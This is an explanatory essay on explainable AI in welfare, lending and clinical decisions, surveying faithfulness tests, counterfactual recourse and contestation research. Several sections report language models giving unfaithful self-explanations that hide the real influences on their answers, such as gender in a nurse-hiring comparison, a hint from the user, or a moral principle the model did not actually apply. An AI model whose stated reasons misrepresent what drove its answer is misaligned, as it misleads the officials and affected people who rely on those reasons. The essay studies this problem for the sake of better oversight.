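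The clinicians saw little need for explanations of simple decisions, such as allocating a bed, ordering routine blood tests or giving pain relief. They wanted explanations when the patient's condition was complex or the diagnosis uncertain. One nurse contrasted moving a patient to another bed with diagnosing a pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. Only two of the 14 clinicians linked the need for explanations to how experienced the clinician was. Rahman and colleagues suggest that junior staff would benefit more from explanations, while senior staff may use them mainly when the software's output contradicts their own view.

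The clinicians also wanted explanations to point to something they could act on. A rising breathing rate is useful, but a long hospital stay is not, because clinicians already know that long stays bring complications and can't undo one. A junior nurse wanted the alert to name sepsis as the likely trigger instead of just reporting a temperature or heart rate.

Rahman and colleagues then showed the participants two explanations of the same alert that listed different factors. This did not bother them much, provided the alert was right, because either explanation would send them to the patient, where they would make their own assessment. However, every alert in the exercise was correct, so the interviews cannot show how clinicians would react to conflicting reasons for a false alarm. Conflicting explanations could also be dangerous when a tool recommends a prescription, even if they are harmless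 in an alert. One senior doctor would trust such a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

An alert could therefore begin with the change and the next step: "Breathing rate up from 18 to 28 in four hours. See the patient now." The fuller reasons can wait for the doctor who decides on treatment. Because the nurse has no time to review such an alert, the FDA regulates the software as a device, and the hospital needs evidence beforehand that the alerts are usually right.

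The case is harder when a patient worries the nurse but the software has raised no alarm. A junior doctor in the study feared that these tools would become "bargaining chips" within the clinical team, because colleagues will always trust written data over someone's intuition. A nurse who sees that a patient has become confused may then struggle to persuade a doctor who sees a low score. If the screen states that the score does not take confusion into account, she can point this out to the doctor.

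## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

When a nurse tells a doctor that the software ignores confusion, that has to be true. A caseworker who signs a letter has even more at stake. Suppose she writes that a claim stood out because of two cash deposits, when the model's score was actually based on the claimant's postcode. She has vouched for a reason that played no part in the score, and she will defend it in good faith to her manager and the tribunal. The same false explanation might waste a developer's afternoon, but here it misleads everyone the caseworker answers to, so nobody asks about the postcode.

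She cannot discover this by reading the explanation more carefully. Somebody has to compare it with what the model does.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. An explanation is *incomplete* if it leaves out a factor that influenced the answer and *unsound* if it cites a factor that did not, and the letter about the deposits is both. An omission is usually harder to catch, because the caseworker can look up a fact the explanation mentions but has no reason to look up one it leaves out.

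### Taking the reasons away

For a feature attribution, a common check is to remove the inputs that the explanation names and run the model again. Suppose the invented fraud model is very simple. It starts every claim at 0.20 and adds 0.35 for cash deposits, 0.17 for a second adult at the address and 0.10 for a missed appointment. This claimant has all three, so he scores 0.82. The explanation names the deposits and the second adult. The test then has two halves:

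1. Remove the two named inputs. The score falls to 0.30, a drop of 0.52. Researchers call this drop *comprehensiveness*, and a large one means that the model depended on the named inputs.
2. Put them back and remove everything else. The score is now 0.72, only 0.10 below the original. Researchers call this shortfall *sufficiency*, confusingly, since a smaller number is better. It means that the named inputs come close to producing the score by themselves.

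If s is the model's score, x is the claim and R is the set of named inputs, the two measures are:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A rival explanation based on the second adult and the missed appointment would do worse on both tests. Removing those two inputs lowers the score by only 0.27, and keeping only those two leaves it 0.35 below the full score.

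A model usually needs some value for every input, so "removing" one means replacing it. The tester could replace the two deposits with none, or with whatever a typical claimant pays in, and the size of the drop would depend on the choice. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines this problem in image models. Replacements that erased more of the information in a picture also more quickly made it unlike anything the model had learned from. The model's reaction to such a picture may reveal little about how it handled the real one.

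### Two accurate lists that disagree

The two halves of the test agree about the fraud model because it only adds up its inputs. They can disagree when inputs interact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example of this involving American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. The official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to be factors that the lender "actually considered or scored".

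An applicant has four weaknesses, and the notice has room for two reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the model's estimate of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent applications for credit add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The points are log-odds, a scale that lenders' models often use to add up influences on a probability.

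One method is to remove each weakness in turn and see how far the score falls. It falls by 4 without the short history, 4 without the heavy credit use, 3 without the late payments and 2.5 without the recent applications. The notice would therefore name the short history and the heavy credit use.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a different method for these notices, Baseline Shapley, which is related to SHAP. It starts from the profile of an approved applicant, adds the weaknesses one by one in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. The joint 4 points appear only once both interacting weaknesses have been added. Each is added after the other in half of the orders, so each gets 2 points. The notice would therefore name the late payments and the recent applications.

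Neither method's calculation is wrong. But if the lender's figure for credit use is wrong, correcting it would take 4 points off the score, more than correcting the figure behind either reason in the Baseline Shapley notice. An applicant who received that notice would have no cause to check the credit-use figure.

The removal test does not settle the matter. Applied to the same model, it gives these results:

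| The two reasons in the notice | Drop when both are removed (higher is better) | Shortfall when only they remain (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, heavy credit use | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, recent applications | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Late payments, heavy credit use | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The first half of the test favours the third pair, the second half favours the second pair, and removing one weakness at a time favours the first. That last method can also miss a penalty. If a model adds a penalty when *either* of two weaknesses is present, and both are, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so the method attributes it to neither.

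Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bare list of reasons does not make clear what is being claimed about the model, so people must choose the test based on how they will use the list. A caseworker who wants to know which entry to check should ask which single correction would lower the score most. If she wants to know whether the named evidence would have triggered the flag on its own, she needs the second half of the removal test.

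Attributions often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite an earlier comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. They trace much of this disagreement to hidden assumptions, such as what a method compares the case with and which neighbouring cases it tries. They want anyone who reports an attribution to state these assumptions.

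The way a developer records a single input can change the explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), sorting ages into bands changed the size of SHAP's score for age by more than its usual random variation in all six conditions tested, but barely changed the ranking of the inputs. With LIME, rerunning the method changed the ranking more than the bands did. A caseworker therefore has better reason to trust the order of a SHAP list than the exact percentages beside it.

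Explanations can also differ because they describe different models, which is a separate problem. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case. In 76.8 per cent of pairs, the models differed on at least one of their three most important inputs. Each explanation may still be faithful to its own model.

### What a faithful explanation cannot prove

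An explanation that passes every test may still not show whether the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue this for several common methods. People hope to catch a model's mistakes by comparing its explanations with common sense, and the paper considers what follows if their common sense is right.

Suppose a claimant learns from a counterfactual explanation that he would have scored below 0.70 if he had deposited €390 instead of €400. He objects that two nearly identical claims deserve the same treatment. If he is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but that may be the hypothetical €390 claim, which should have been flagged too.

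Or suppose LIME indicates that, among claims like his, larger unexplained deposits lower the suspicion of fraud. If that makes no sense, and LIME's simple model fits the real one closely enough, then the real model's estimates must be wrong for some nearby claims, though its estimate for his claim could still be accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar result for Anchors, a method that searches for a rule that nearly guarantees the model's answer.

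In each case, the explanation shows only that the model makes an error on this case or a similar one. Most models make some errors, so this gives the office little reason to reverse a particular decision. Common sense can also be wrong. A lender may rightly treat a 17-year-old applicant differently from an 18-year-old, even if they are otherwise alike.

The argument is convincing, but explanations can still help someone find better evidence. If an attribution leads the caseworker to the address entry, and the brother's new tenancy agreement proves that the entry is out of date, she has one of the grounds for reversal that Freiesleben and colleagues accept.

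Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases more than the prediction alone does, and they prove that SHAP explanations are not informative for decision trees of unlimited size. Someone who knows only such a tree's score and SHAP values for a claim cannot safely conclude how it would treat any other claim. If she also knows that the tree applies only a few tests before it gives a score, SHAP becomes informative. Counterfactuals likewise become informative if she knows that small changes to a claim cannot cause sudden jumps in the score.

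The proof concerns a reader who has no access to the model beyond the explanation. The benefits office can learn much more because it can rerun its model freely. The claimant has only the letter and so is closer to the reader in the proof. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests supplying the missing knowledge on a card that states what an explanation guarantees. It works out one card for loan decisions and one for medical diagnosis.

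### Changing one fact

For a language model that writes out its own reasons, researchers often use a *counterfactual test*. They change one fact in the question, see whether the answer moves, and check whether the explanation named that fact. (Counterfactuals can also serve as advice to the affected person, but here they only test the explanation.)

Luo and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier research by Katie Matton and others, who asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was an intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. They then swapped only the genders and recorded the answers over 100 trials.

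| | A is a man, B is a woman | A is a woman, B is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that chose A | 26% | 70% |
| Explanations that cited traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations that cited age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations that cited gender | 0% | 0% |

The swap moved A's share by 44 percentage points, so gender strongly influenced the answer, but no explanation mentioned it. One explanation gave B's problem-solving skills as the reason to prefer her. Another, from after the swap, listed A's age and life experience as a possible advantage. A hiring manager could have signed either one without suspecting that gender had influenced the answer.

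To score a model over many such tests, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which uses the results as a training reward, sorts each change into one of four groups. Here is an invented set of 100 changes:

| | Explanation named the fact | Explanation did not name it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the fact moved the answer | 30 | 10 (incomplete) |
| Changing the fact did not move the answer | 15 (unsound) | 45 |

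The score is the correlation between influence and mention:

(30 × 45 − 10 × 15) ÷ √(40 × 60 × 45 × 55) ≈ 0.49

A perfect explainer would score 1. Because the score is a correlation, a model could not do well by naming every fact in the file. It would never leave out an influence, but it would get no credit because its explanations would not distinguish the facts that mattered from those that did not.

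Some researchers doubt that tests like these suit language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model may give different answers to the same question, and that removing a comma can change its answer. It may also ignore the file and rely on what it learned in training. Such models can still predict whether a text is positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling.

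Repeating the test many times solves much of the first problem. A change from 26 to 70 per cent over many trials is hard to attribute to chance, whereas a caseworker who changes one fact and reruns the model once may see only random variation. For the second problem, testers could measure how much harmless rewording changes the answer and compare that with the effect of changing the fact. The third problem is harder to solve, because the answer may depend on something that nobody can remove from the file.

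### Predicting the next answer

A tester can also check whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related cases, a property called *simulatability*. If the explanation gives the model's real criteria, a reader should be able to apply them to the next case.

A reader may predict a model's answers well without an explanation, so researchers compare predictions made with and without one. The reader sees the original case, the model's answer to it and a new case, and predicts the model's answer to the new case. The reader then sees the explanation and predicts again.

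gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If a reader correctly predicts 70 of the model's 100 answers without explanations and 79 with them, the gain is 9 percentage points. The largest possible gain was 30 points, so the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30 per cent. A negative gain means readers would have predicted better without the explanations.

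*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduced this normalised measure and applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions on topics such as heart disease, income and whether an employee was likely to resign, and also faced moral dilemmas. Except in the dilemmas, each new case was a real record that differed from the first in at most two details. Five other language models acted as the reader.

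Explanations helped in every case. The normalised gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the readers' mistakes. A model's own explanations also helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, than those from another company's model that had given the same answer. That advantage is small, but it suggests that models have some information about their own criteria that an outside observer lacks. It counts against the claim in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models have no access to the process behind their answers.

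In the same experiment, some explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. These made up about 15 per cent of explanations from the weakest model and about 6 to 9 per cent of those from the leading companies' models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Anyone who had defended the first choice by citing that principle would have relied on a rule the model did not apply.

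Newer models have since replaced the ones in this experiment, but they may not explain themselves more faithfully. Explanations improved with size among the smaller open models, but showed no clear trend among the large commercial ones.

### When the readers are people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-ups to general-knowledge questions, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it.

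Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. (Participants saw the explanation on their second attempt, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the question again.)

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people understand the model. Their figures are more worrying for a caseworker, because readers became much more confident but hardly any better at predicting its answers. The volunteers' comments help explain why. Explanations were useful when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but people had to guess when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One participant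 read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo and colleagues propose a way to deal with incomplete explanations without retraining the model:

1. Ask the model for its answer and its explanation.
2. Have a second model find every fact in the question that the explanation did not cite, and rewrite the question without those facts.
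3. Put the shorter question to the first model in a new conversation, and use the new answer and explanation.

A fact removed from the question cannot secretly affect the answer. The first test of this method used questions in which the user hinted at an answer, as in "I like 'implausible' out of all the options." It covered two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and focused on questions where the hint had changed the answer. The models' ordinary explanations were worse than useless on these questions, with normalised gains of −8 and −19 per cent. The new method raised the gains to 21 and 13 per cent.

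Hints like these could easily turn up in an office. If the caseworker types "this looks like fraud to me" and asks a language model to assess the case, her remark may lead the model to answer that it is fraud, while its explanation gives other reasons. She would then mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

The results were weaker on a second set of questions, designed to bring out social stereotypes. The method halved the number of hidden influences for the larger Qwen3.5-27B, from 12 to 6. It did not reduce them for Qwen3.5-9B, which cited different facts each time, so the second model also removed different facts each time. The method also does not address unsound explanations, although combining it with a technique that splits the question into parts reduced them for Qwen3.5-27B.

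This method mainly corrects the answer, by having the model decide again using only the facts its explanation mentioned. That is welcome if the explanation left out a candidate's gender. But if it left out a letter in which the claimant's friend confirms that the deposits repaid a loan, the method would delete the letter and the model would decide without it. The caseworker accountable for the decision has a duty to consider that letter, so she should see a list of everything the method removed.

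### Why the results point in different directions

On the same scale, the three sets of results look like this. The last figure is calculated from Hong and Roth's accuracy rates.

| Explanations | Who made the predictions | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| 18 models, all seven sets of questions (Mayne and colleagues) | Five language models | 11% to 37% |
| The same models, moral dilemmas only | Five language models | 6% on average |
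| Two small models, questions where a hint had changed the answer (Luo and colleagues) | One language model | −8% and −19% |
| Three small or medium-sized models, questions about stereotypes (Luo and colleagues) | One language model | 1%, 5% and 10% |
| GPT-4, general-knowledge questions (Hong and Roth) | 28 people | About 5% |

The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap between the first row and the next three. When a model predicts heart disease from a patient's age and symptoms, its criteria are fairly easy to state, and there is no obvious reason for the explanation to omit them. But if a hint or a stereotype has affected the answer, the explanation tends to leave out that influence, which the reader needs to know about. Luo and colleagues also selected questions on which a hint had worked, so their negative figures describe explanations under unfavourable conditions rather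 than in typical use.

How much an explanation helps also depends on who reads it. In Hong and Roth's experiment, volunteers gained an average of 2 percentage points from the explanations, while language models making the same kind of predictions gained between 15 and 32. This may overstate the language models' gain, because they could apparently decline to guess, and explanations may have helped partly by making them answer more often. Even so, a supplier that tests its explanations only on other language models could greatly overestimate how much they will help a caseworker.

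The favourable and unfavourable findings are therefore compatible. A model's explanations can be informative on average and still fail when the model has relied on something it should have ignored, which is when the person who signs the decision most needs an accurate explanation. The caseworker also cannot tell from an average whether the explanation in front of her is misleading.

The official who signs the decision letter can partly check whether an explanation is true to the model if her office lets her rerun the claim. She should first change the facts the explanation cites, such as the claimant's deposits, to see whether they made a difference. Then she should change the things she hopes made no difference, such as the claimant's name, the postcode and any opinion she typed into the request. If the model is a language model, she needs to run each version several times. If changing the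 postcode changes the recommendation, she should not sign a letter that mentions only the deposits.

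## What makes an explanation usable for challenging or changing a decision?

Suppose the caseworker reruns the claim, confirms that the second adult listed at the address, the claimant's brother, raised the score, and writes to tell the claimant. If the brother does live there, the claimant may ask what must change for payments to resume, but if he moved out in February, the claimant will want the office to reverse the suspension. The first request accepts the office's rule and the second disputes a fact, so an explanation that helps with one may not help with the other.

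### Advice for next time and grounds for a challenge

Recourse, meaning advice on how to qualify next time, treats the original decision as sound, whereas a challenge disputes it. Huang and Grote add that a challenge makes the person and the institution opponents, because the person suspects an error that the institution may not want anyone to find.

The claimant could argue that the register is out of date, that cash deposits are a poor sign of fraud, or that the office should not have used a score meant for choosing which claims to check to stop his payments.

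| What the claimant wants | What he needs to know | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| To qualify next time | Which facts count, and which of them he can change | The claimant |
| To correct the data | The entry, its source and its date | The caseworker |
| To attack the rule | Why the office counts cash deposits, and how often they turn out to be innocent | The manager, or whoever makes the rules |
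| To attack the way the office used the score | What the caseworker checked before she signed | The tribunal |

### The smallest change that would alter the result

Advice on how to qualify usually takes the form of a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions and discussed three uses for them: understanding a decision, contesting it and altering future ones. Software finds a counterfactual by solving an optimisation problem:

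minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the claim as recorded and x′ is an altered copy. The function f gives the model's output, in this case whether the score is above 0.70, and d measures how much the copy differs from the original.

In the simple fraud model used earlier, single changes to this claim would lower its score of 0.82 as follows:

| Change | New score | Does the flag disappear? |
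|---|---|---|
| No missed appointment | 0.72 | No |
| One adult at the address | 0.65 | Yes |
| No cash deposits | 0.47 | Yes |

If d counts the facts that change, the last two rows tie. A designer might break the tie by deciding that changing a household is three times as hard as changing how money arrives, and the software would then recommend avoiding cash deposits. That may be good advice for a claimant who lives with his brother, but one whose brother has already left needs the other answer. He only has to prove that his household has changed, so the designer's estimate of how hard that change is doesn't matter to him.

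### Why one counterfactual is weak evidence

Huang and Grote set a modest standard for grounds to contest a decision. The information must be enough to trigger a review, but it need not be enough to win it. They conclude that a single counterfactual often fails to meet even this standard, and they consider different kinds of mistake.

A counterfactual explanation is most useful for challenging a decision when it reveals discrimination. An applicant who learns that he would have got an interview had he been white has strong grounds for a review. But software that gives advice is supposed to leave out race, sex and age, because nobody can act on them. Software that is better at giving advice is therefore less likely to produce the counterfactual this applicant needs.

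Testing each characteristic separately may also miss a forbidden influence. A model that rejects a Black woman might still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were both. Checking every combination of n yes-or-no characteristics takes 2ⁿ − 1 tests, or three for two characteristics and 31 for five. An employer that controls the explanations can also disclose a harmless one, such as that she would have got an interview if she had a PhD. Huang and Grote therefore argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reveals a forbidden influence, even if a smaller change would also have altered the decision.

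A generally accurate model may be wrong about an unusual person. In one example, a model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see this.

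A counterfactual is a roundabout way to expose wrong data. Suppose a bank has recorded an applicant's debts as 52 per cent of her income when they are 35 per cent. She will spot the mistake if the bank tells her that a ratio below 40 per cent would have been enough for approval, but not if it tells her that she needed larger savings. The bank could more simply show her the 52 per cent figure and ask whether it is right.

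The argument is persuasive for decisions that a machine makes alone, which are the only ones Huang and Grote consider. The claimant's task is harder when a person decides with a model's advice. If he shows that his score should have been 0.65, he has shown that the caseworker might never have opened his file. She may still have good reason to ask about the deposits, so he has to answer her reasons as well as challenge the model's score.

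### Several questions, and someone to help ask them

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let affected people query the model themselves. The claimant might ask for three reruns: one with one adult at the address, one without the deposits, and one with a different postcode. The postcode rerun would be useless as advice, since he won't move house to change the result, but it could reveal the best ground for a challenge. Because he chooses the reruns, the office can't pick only the results that suit it.

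The number of questions has to be limited because, with enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. But a limit is also a problem, because people often don't know which facts about themselves matter. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who can't say which of her habits might be causing it until a doctor asks the right questions.

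Huang and Grote therefore suggest that caseworkers help people choose their questions. These caseworkers would assist the affected person, much like the counselors in the Vienna interface project, and would not be the officials who sign the decisions. They would need legal and statistical knowledge and experience of earlier challenges. Employing them would be expensive, and nobody has tested whether their help leads to more successful challenges. Huang and Grote present the idea as one practical option and warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap solution that works without this help.

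### Two rules and one reason

The fraud model adds up its inputs, so a single change can bring the score below the cut-off. Eligibility rules often work differently. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes an imaginary family that applies for American public housing with more than $100,000 in assets and a home it owns and could live in. Either fact alone rules the family out.

| | Owns no suitable home | Owns a suitable home |
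|---|---|---|
| **Assets within the limit** | Admitted, if otherwise eligible | Refused |
| **Assets over the limit** | Refused | Refused (this family) |

The explanation from the language model Gemma-4-12B was that the family's assets were too high. That is true, and the explanation cited the right regulation. But if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it moves up one cell in the table and gets another refusal. If it instead sells the home and keeps the money, it moves one cell to the left and is still refused. Changing either fact alone doesn't change the outcome, so a counterfactual test of faithfulness that altered one fact at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

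An explanation helps such a family only if it names at least one fact from every independent ground for refusal. If R₁ to Rₖ are the smallest sets of facts that would each justify the refusal, and C is the set of facts in the explanation that the person could change while still asking for the same thing, the condition is:

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k

For this family, R₁ contains the assets and R₂ contains the home, so an explanation that names only the assets leaves out R₂. One reason is enough when all the grounds share a fact. For example, in one set of software permissions that Arunkumar tested, every ground depended on the user's role, so changing the role addressed them all.

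A challenge can fail in the same way. If the agency names only the family's assets as a ground, the family can prove that the agency overstated them and still be ineligible because of its home, about which it has prepared no evidence. The agency also benefits from naming both grounds, because a court might refuse to let it add the second one later, as happened to the English council in *Ermakov*.

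### How often a true reason was useless

To measure how often this happens, Arunkumar wrote seven sets of rules as computer programs. Four decide whether software may carry out a request, and three approximate American rules on food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. Each program uses at most ten facts, so Arunkumar could list every combination and know exactly which changes would reverse each refusal. From each set, Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with one.

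Twenty language models received the request, the decision and the rules, and had to explain the refusal in two to four sentences for an audit log. Each answered every prompt five times. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and the program checked whether any change to those facts could reverse the refusal. For the refusals with several reasons, the results were:

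| Models | Explanations that named enough facts to reverse the refusal |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23% to 70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44% to 97% |
| 5 commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |

Nearly 18,000 of these explanations gave at least one complete and correct ground for refusal, but in 37 per cent of those cases a person who acted on the explanation would still have been refused. The figure was 79 per cent for Gemma-3-12B and 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The commercial models did worse when a refusal had four or more independent grounds. They named enough facts to change the outcome in 84 per cent of those cases, and the small models did so in 12 per cent.

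Checking that the reasons were true did not expose the useless explanations. When Arunkumar asked three language models to judge whether the reasons were correct, they gave high marks to between 84 and 89 per cent of explanations. The best judge, GPT-6 Luna, did far better when asked whether changing exactly the facts given as reasons would get the request approved. Its ratings then separated useful from useless explanations with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that a caseworker who checks whether a draft letter is true should also ask whether she would approve the claim if the claimant did exactly what the letter implies.

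Telling Gemma-3-12B to name every rule behind the refusal also helped, raising its success rate from 23 to 84 per cent. Asking models what the person should change made almost no difference, although Arunkumar tried this with only three small models. Those models did best when the prompt contained a complete list of grounds from the program that made the decision, succeeding 95 per cent of the time on average. An office that has its rules in software should therefore take the grounds from there and use the language model only for the wording.

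The test behind these figures was lenient in one respect, because an explanation passed if it named the right facts, even if it didn't suggest a change that would work. In a separate test, 13 models wrote to the person directly, and Arunkumar applied exactly the changes they proposed. The changes worked in 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Eleven of the 13 were small open models, so the strongest models available would probably do better.

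The study cannot show how many real applicants receive useless advice, because Arunkumar counted every combination of facts as equally likely, whereas most real refusals may have only one ground. In the three sets of benefit rules, between 45 and 86 per cent of the refusals with several grounds could not be reversed by anything the applicant could reasonably change, because a fact such as citizenship or an old conviction was enough to rule the applicant out. An honest letter to such an applicant would say that no change will help and explain how to dispute the facts or the rule. Arunkumar did not measure whether models write such letters.

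### Checking a letter against the law

Software can also compare the reasons in a letter with the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system of this kind for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network, here a language model, with formal logic. It works in four steps:

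1. Software extracts a fixed vocabulary, including terms such as "gross income" and "household size", from the state's manual of eligibility rules.
2. OpenAI's o1 translates each provision into a logical rule, which the system stores with its citation.
3. For each case, o1 translates the county's explanation into the same vocabulary, and the system adds the facts of the case.
4. A solver, which is a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, compares the rules, the facts, the explanation and the outcome. If they conflict, it lists a small set of provisions responsible.

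In one case from 2020, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a conflict and cited the income rule.

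They repeated this with 50 appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They checked each decision with its original outcome and again with the outcome reversed, for a total of 100 checks. The system was right in about 98 per cent of them, and all its mistakes concerned student status. It was worse at identifying the provisions behind a conflict. On a scale where 1 is perfect and both missing and superfluous provisions lower the score, it got 0.83 for citizenship but only 0.51 for income. If it always included the right provision, a score of 0.51 means that about two of every three provisions it listed were superfluous.

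The test was too easy to show that the system would catch a bad letter. A county is unlikely to tell a man that he qualifies because his income is too high. It is more likely to cite last year's limit or overlook an exemption, but the test included no letters altered in these ways. The test therefore doesn't support Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's claim that the system finds violations in explanations that look reasonable.

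All the test cases also depended on a single provision. The letter about the housing applicants' assets would probably pass a check like this one, because the solver looks for contradictions. Excess assets do justify a refusal, and leaving out the second ground doesn't contradict the rules.

The system takes the facts as given and can't apply standards that call for discretion. At his hearing, the man from San Diego accepted the county's figures. He objected that someone had told him unemployment benefit would not count, and added that the benefit might end that month. The rule in the worked example compares a total with a limit, so it can't determine what belongs in the total or how much income the county could reasonably expect him to receive. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also stress that a conflict shows only that the explanation fails to justify the decision, which may still be correct. And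 if o1 mistranslates a rule, the solver's reasoning will be valid but based on the wrong law.

A caseworker could still run such a check before signing, since it takes little effort and might catch a letter that cites the wrong ground. If the letter passes, she must also ask whether the address entry is true.

### What professionals do with the information

The claimant's reply will give the caseworker something to act on, and she may need different information from him to do so. The catalogue that Mansi and colleagues compiled from their interviews with doctors and teachers is the most detailed list of what professionals might do. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI system's advice, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. Of the 60 actions, 13 take place in the software, such as correcting data, and 17 outside it, such as consulting a colleague.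 The other 30 are changes in what people think, such as recognising another option. The 12 kinds of information fall into four groups:

| Group | Kinds of information | An action that followed from it |
|---|---|---|
| The case and the model | How this person's data led to the output; what other data would have produced | Asking for help with the system |
| How developers made the model | Its design and accuracy; the developers' assumptions; the sources of its data | Deciding whether to use it |
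| The surrounding work | Trusted outside sources; the qualifications of developers and users; other users' experiences; relationships with other users | Consulting someone about the decision |
| Answering for the result | How to get help or correct a mistake; consequences for the user; consequences for others | Talking to the people affected |

A counterfactual explanation supplies only one of the 12 kinds of information, the result that different data would have produced. The participants referred most often to outside sources they trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards. Information about how to get help led to the most actions outside the software. One teacher, on reading that a model was 95 per cent accurate, wondered what happened to the other 5 per cent and whether those students would know how to correct the mistake. Another said that waiting a semester for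 a correction would destroy any faith in the system, because the placement had to be made now.

Participants mentioned mental actions, such as trusting the system more, 2,190 times, compared with 270 actions outside the software and 200 within it. Mansi and colleagues conclude that designers have neglected mental actions. But the method probably inflated the difference, because participants were thinking aloud about a picture of a screen and couldn't use its buttons. Counting increased trust as an action is also risky, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation would then count as actionable.

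The catalogue is more useful for making designers state in advance which action each piece of information should lead to, so that they can check whether anyone takes it. Mansi and colleagues imagine a child-welfare tool whose designers expect a risk score to change which families a worker investigates, but who then find that workers mostly want to discuss the case with someone. In the benefits office, the line "last confirmed in January" should lead the caseworker to phone about the brother. If she never does, perhaps because she has four minutes for the file, clearer wording won't help.

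### When the rule is the problem

Sometimes the data are right and the letter gives every reason for the decision, but the rule is unfair. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, presented a case like this to 14 European experts on AI regulation, some of whom had helped shape the EU's AI Act. France's family benefits agency uses a model to predict welfare fraud among 13 million households, and about 100,000 a year face a detailed investigation as a result. The experts had to advise an imaginary woman whom the model had flagged, and then the agency.

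One expert thought that the woman "doesn't stand a chance", because the model's indicators were biased against people like her and she could hardly change them. A faithful explanation would tell her which indicators had affected the decision, but she would have no error to point to, since the model had worked as its designers intended. Several experts said that explanations and appeals in individual cases would achieve little until someone dealt with the policy behind the system.

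The experts mostly agreed that people need an explanation before they can contest a decision. They meant both a *descriptive* explanation of how the system works and a *normative* one, close to the justifications that Kolářová and Schmude call for. The woman needs the normative explanation to challenge the policy. The experts also distinguished individual from collective challenges, and challenges in court from those made through an ombudsperson or mediator. Many knew the court routes well but were unfamiliar with research on the alternatives, which may partly explain why the regulations cover them so little.

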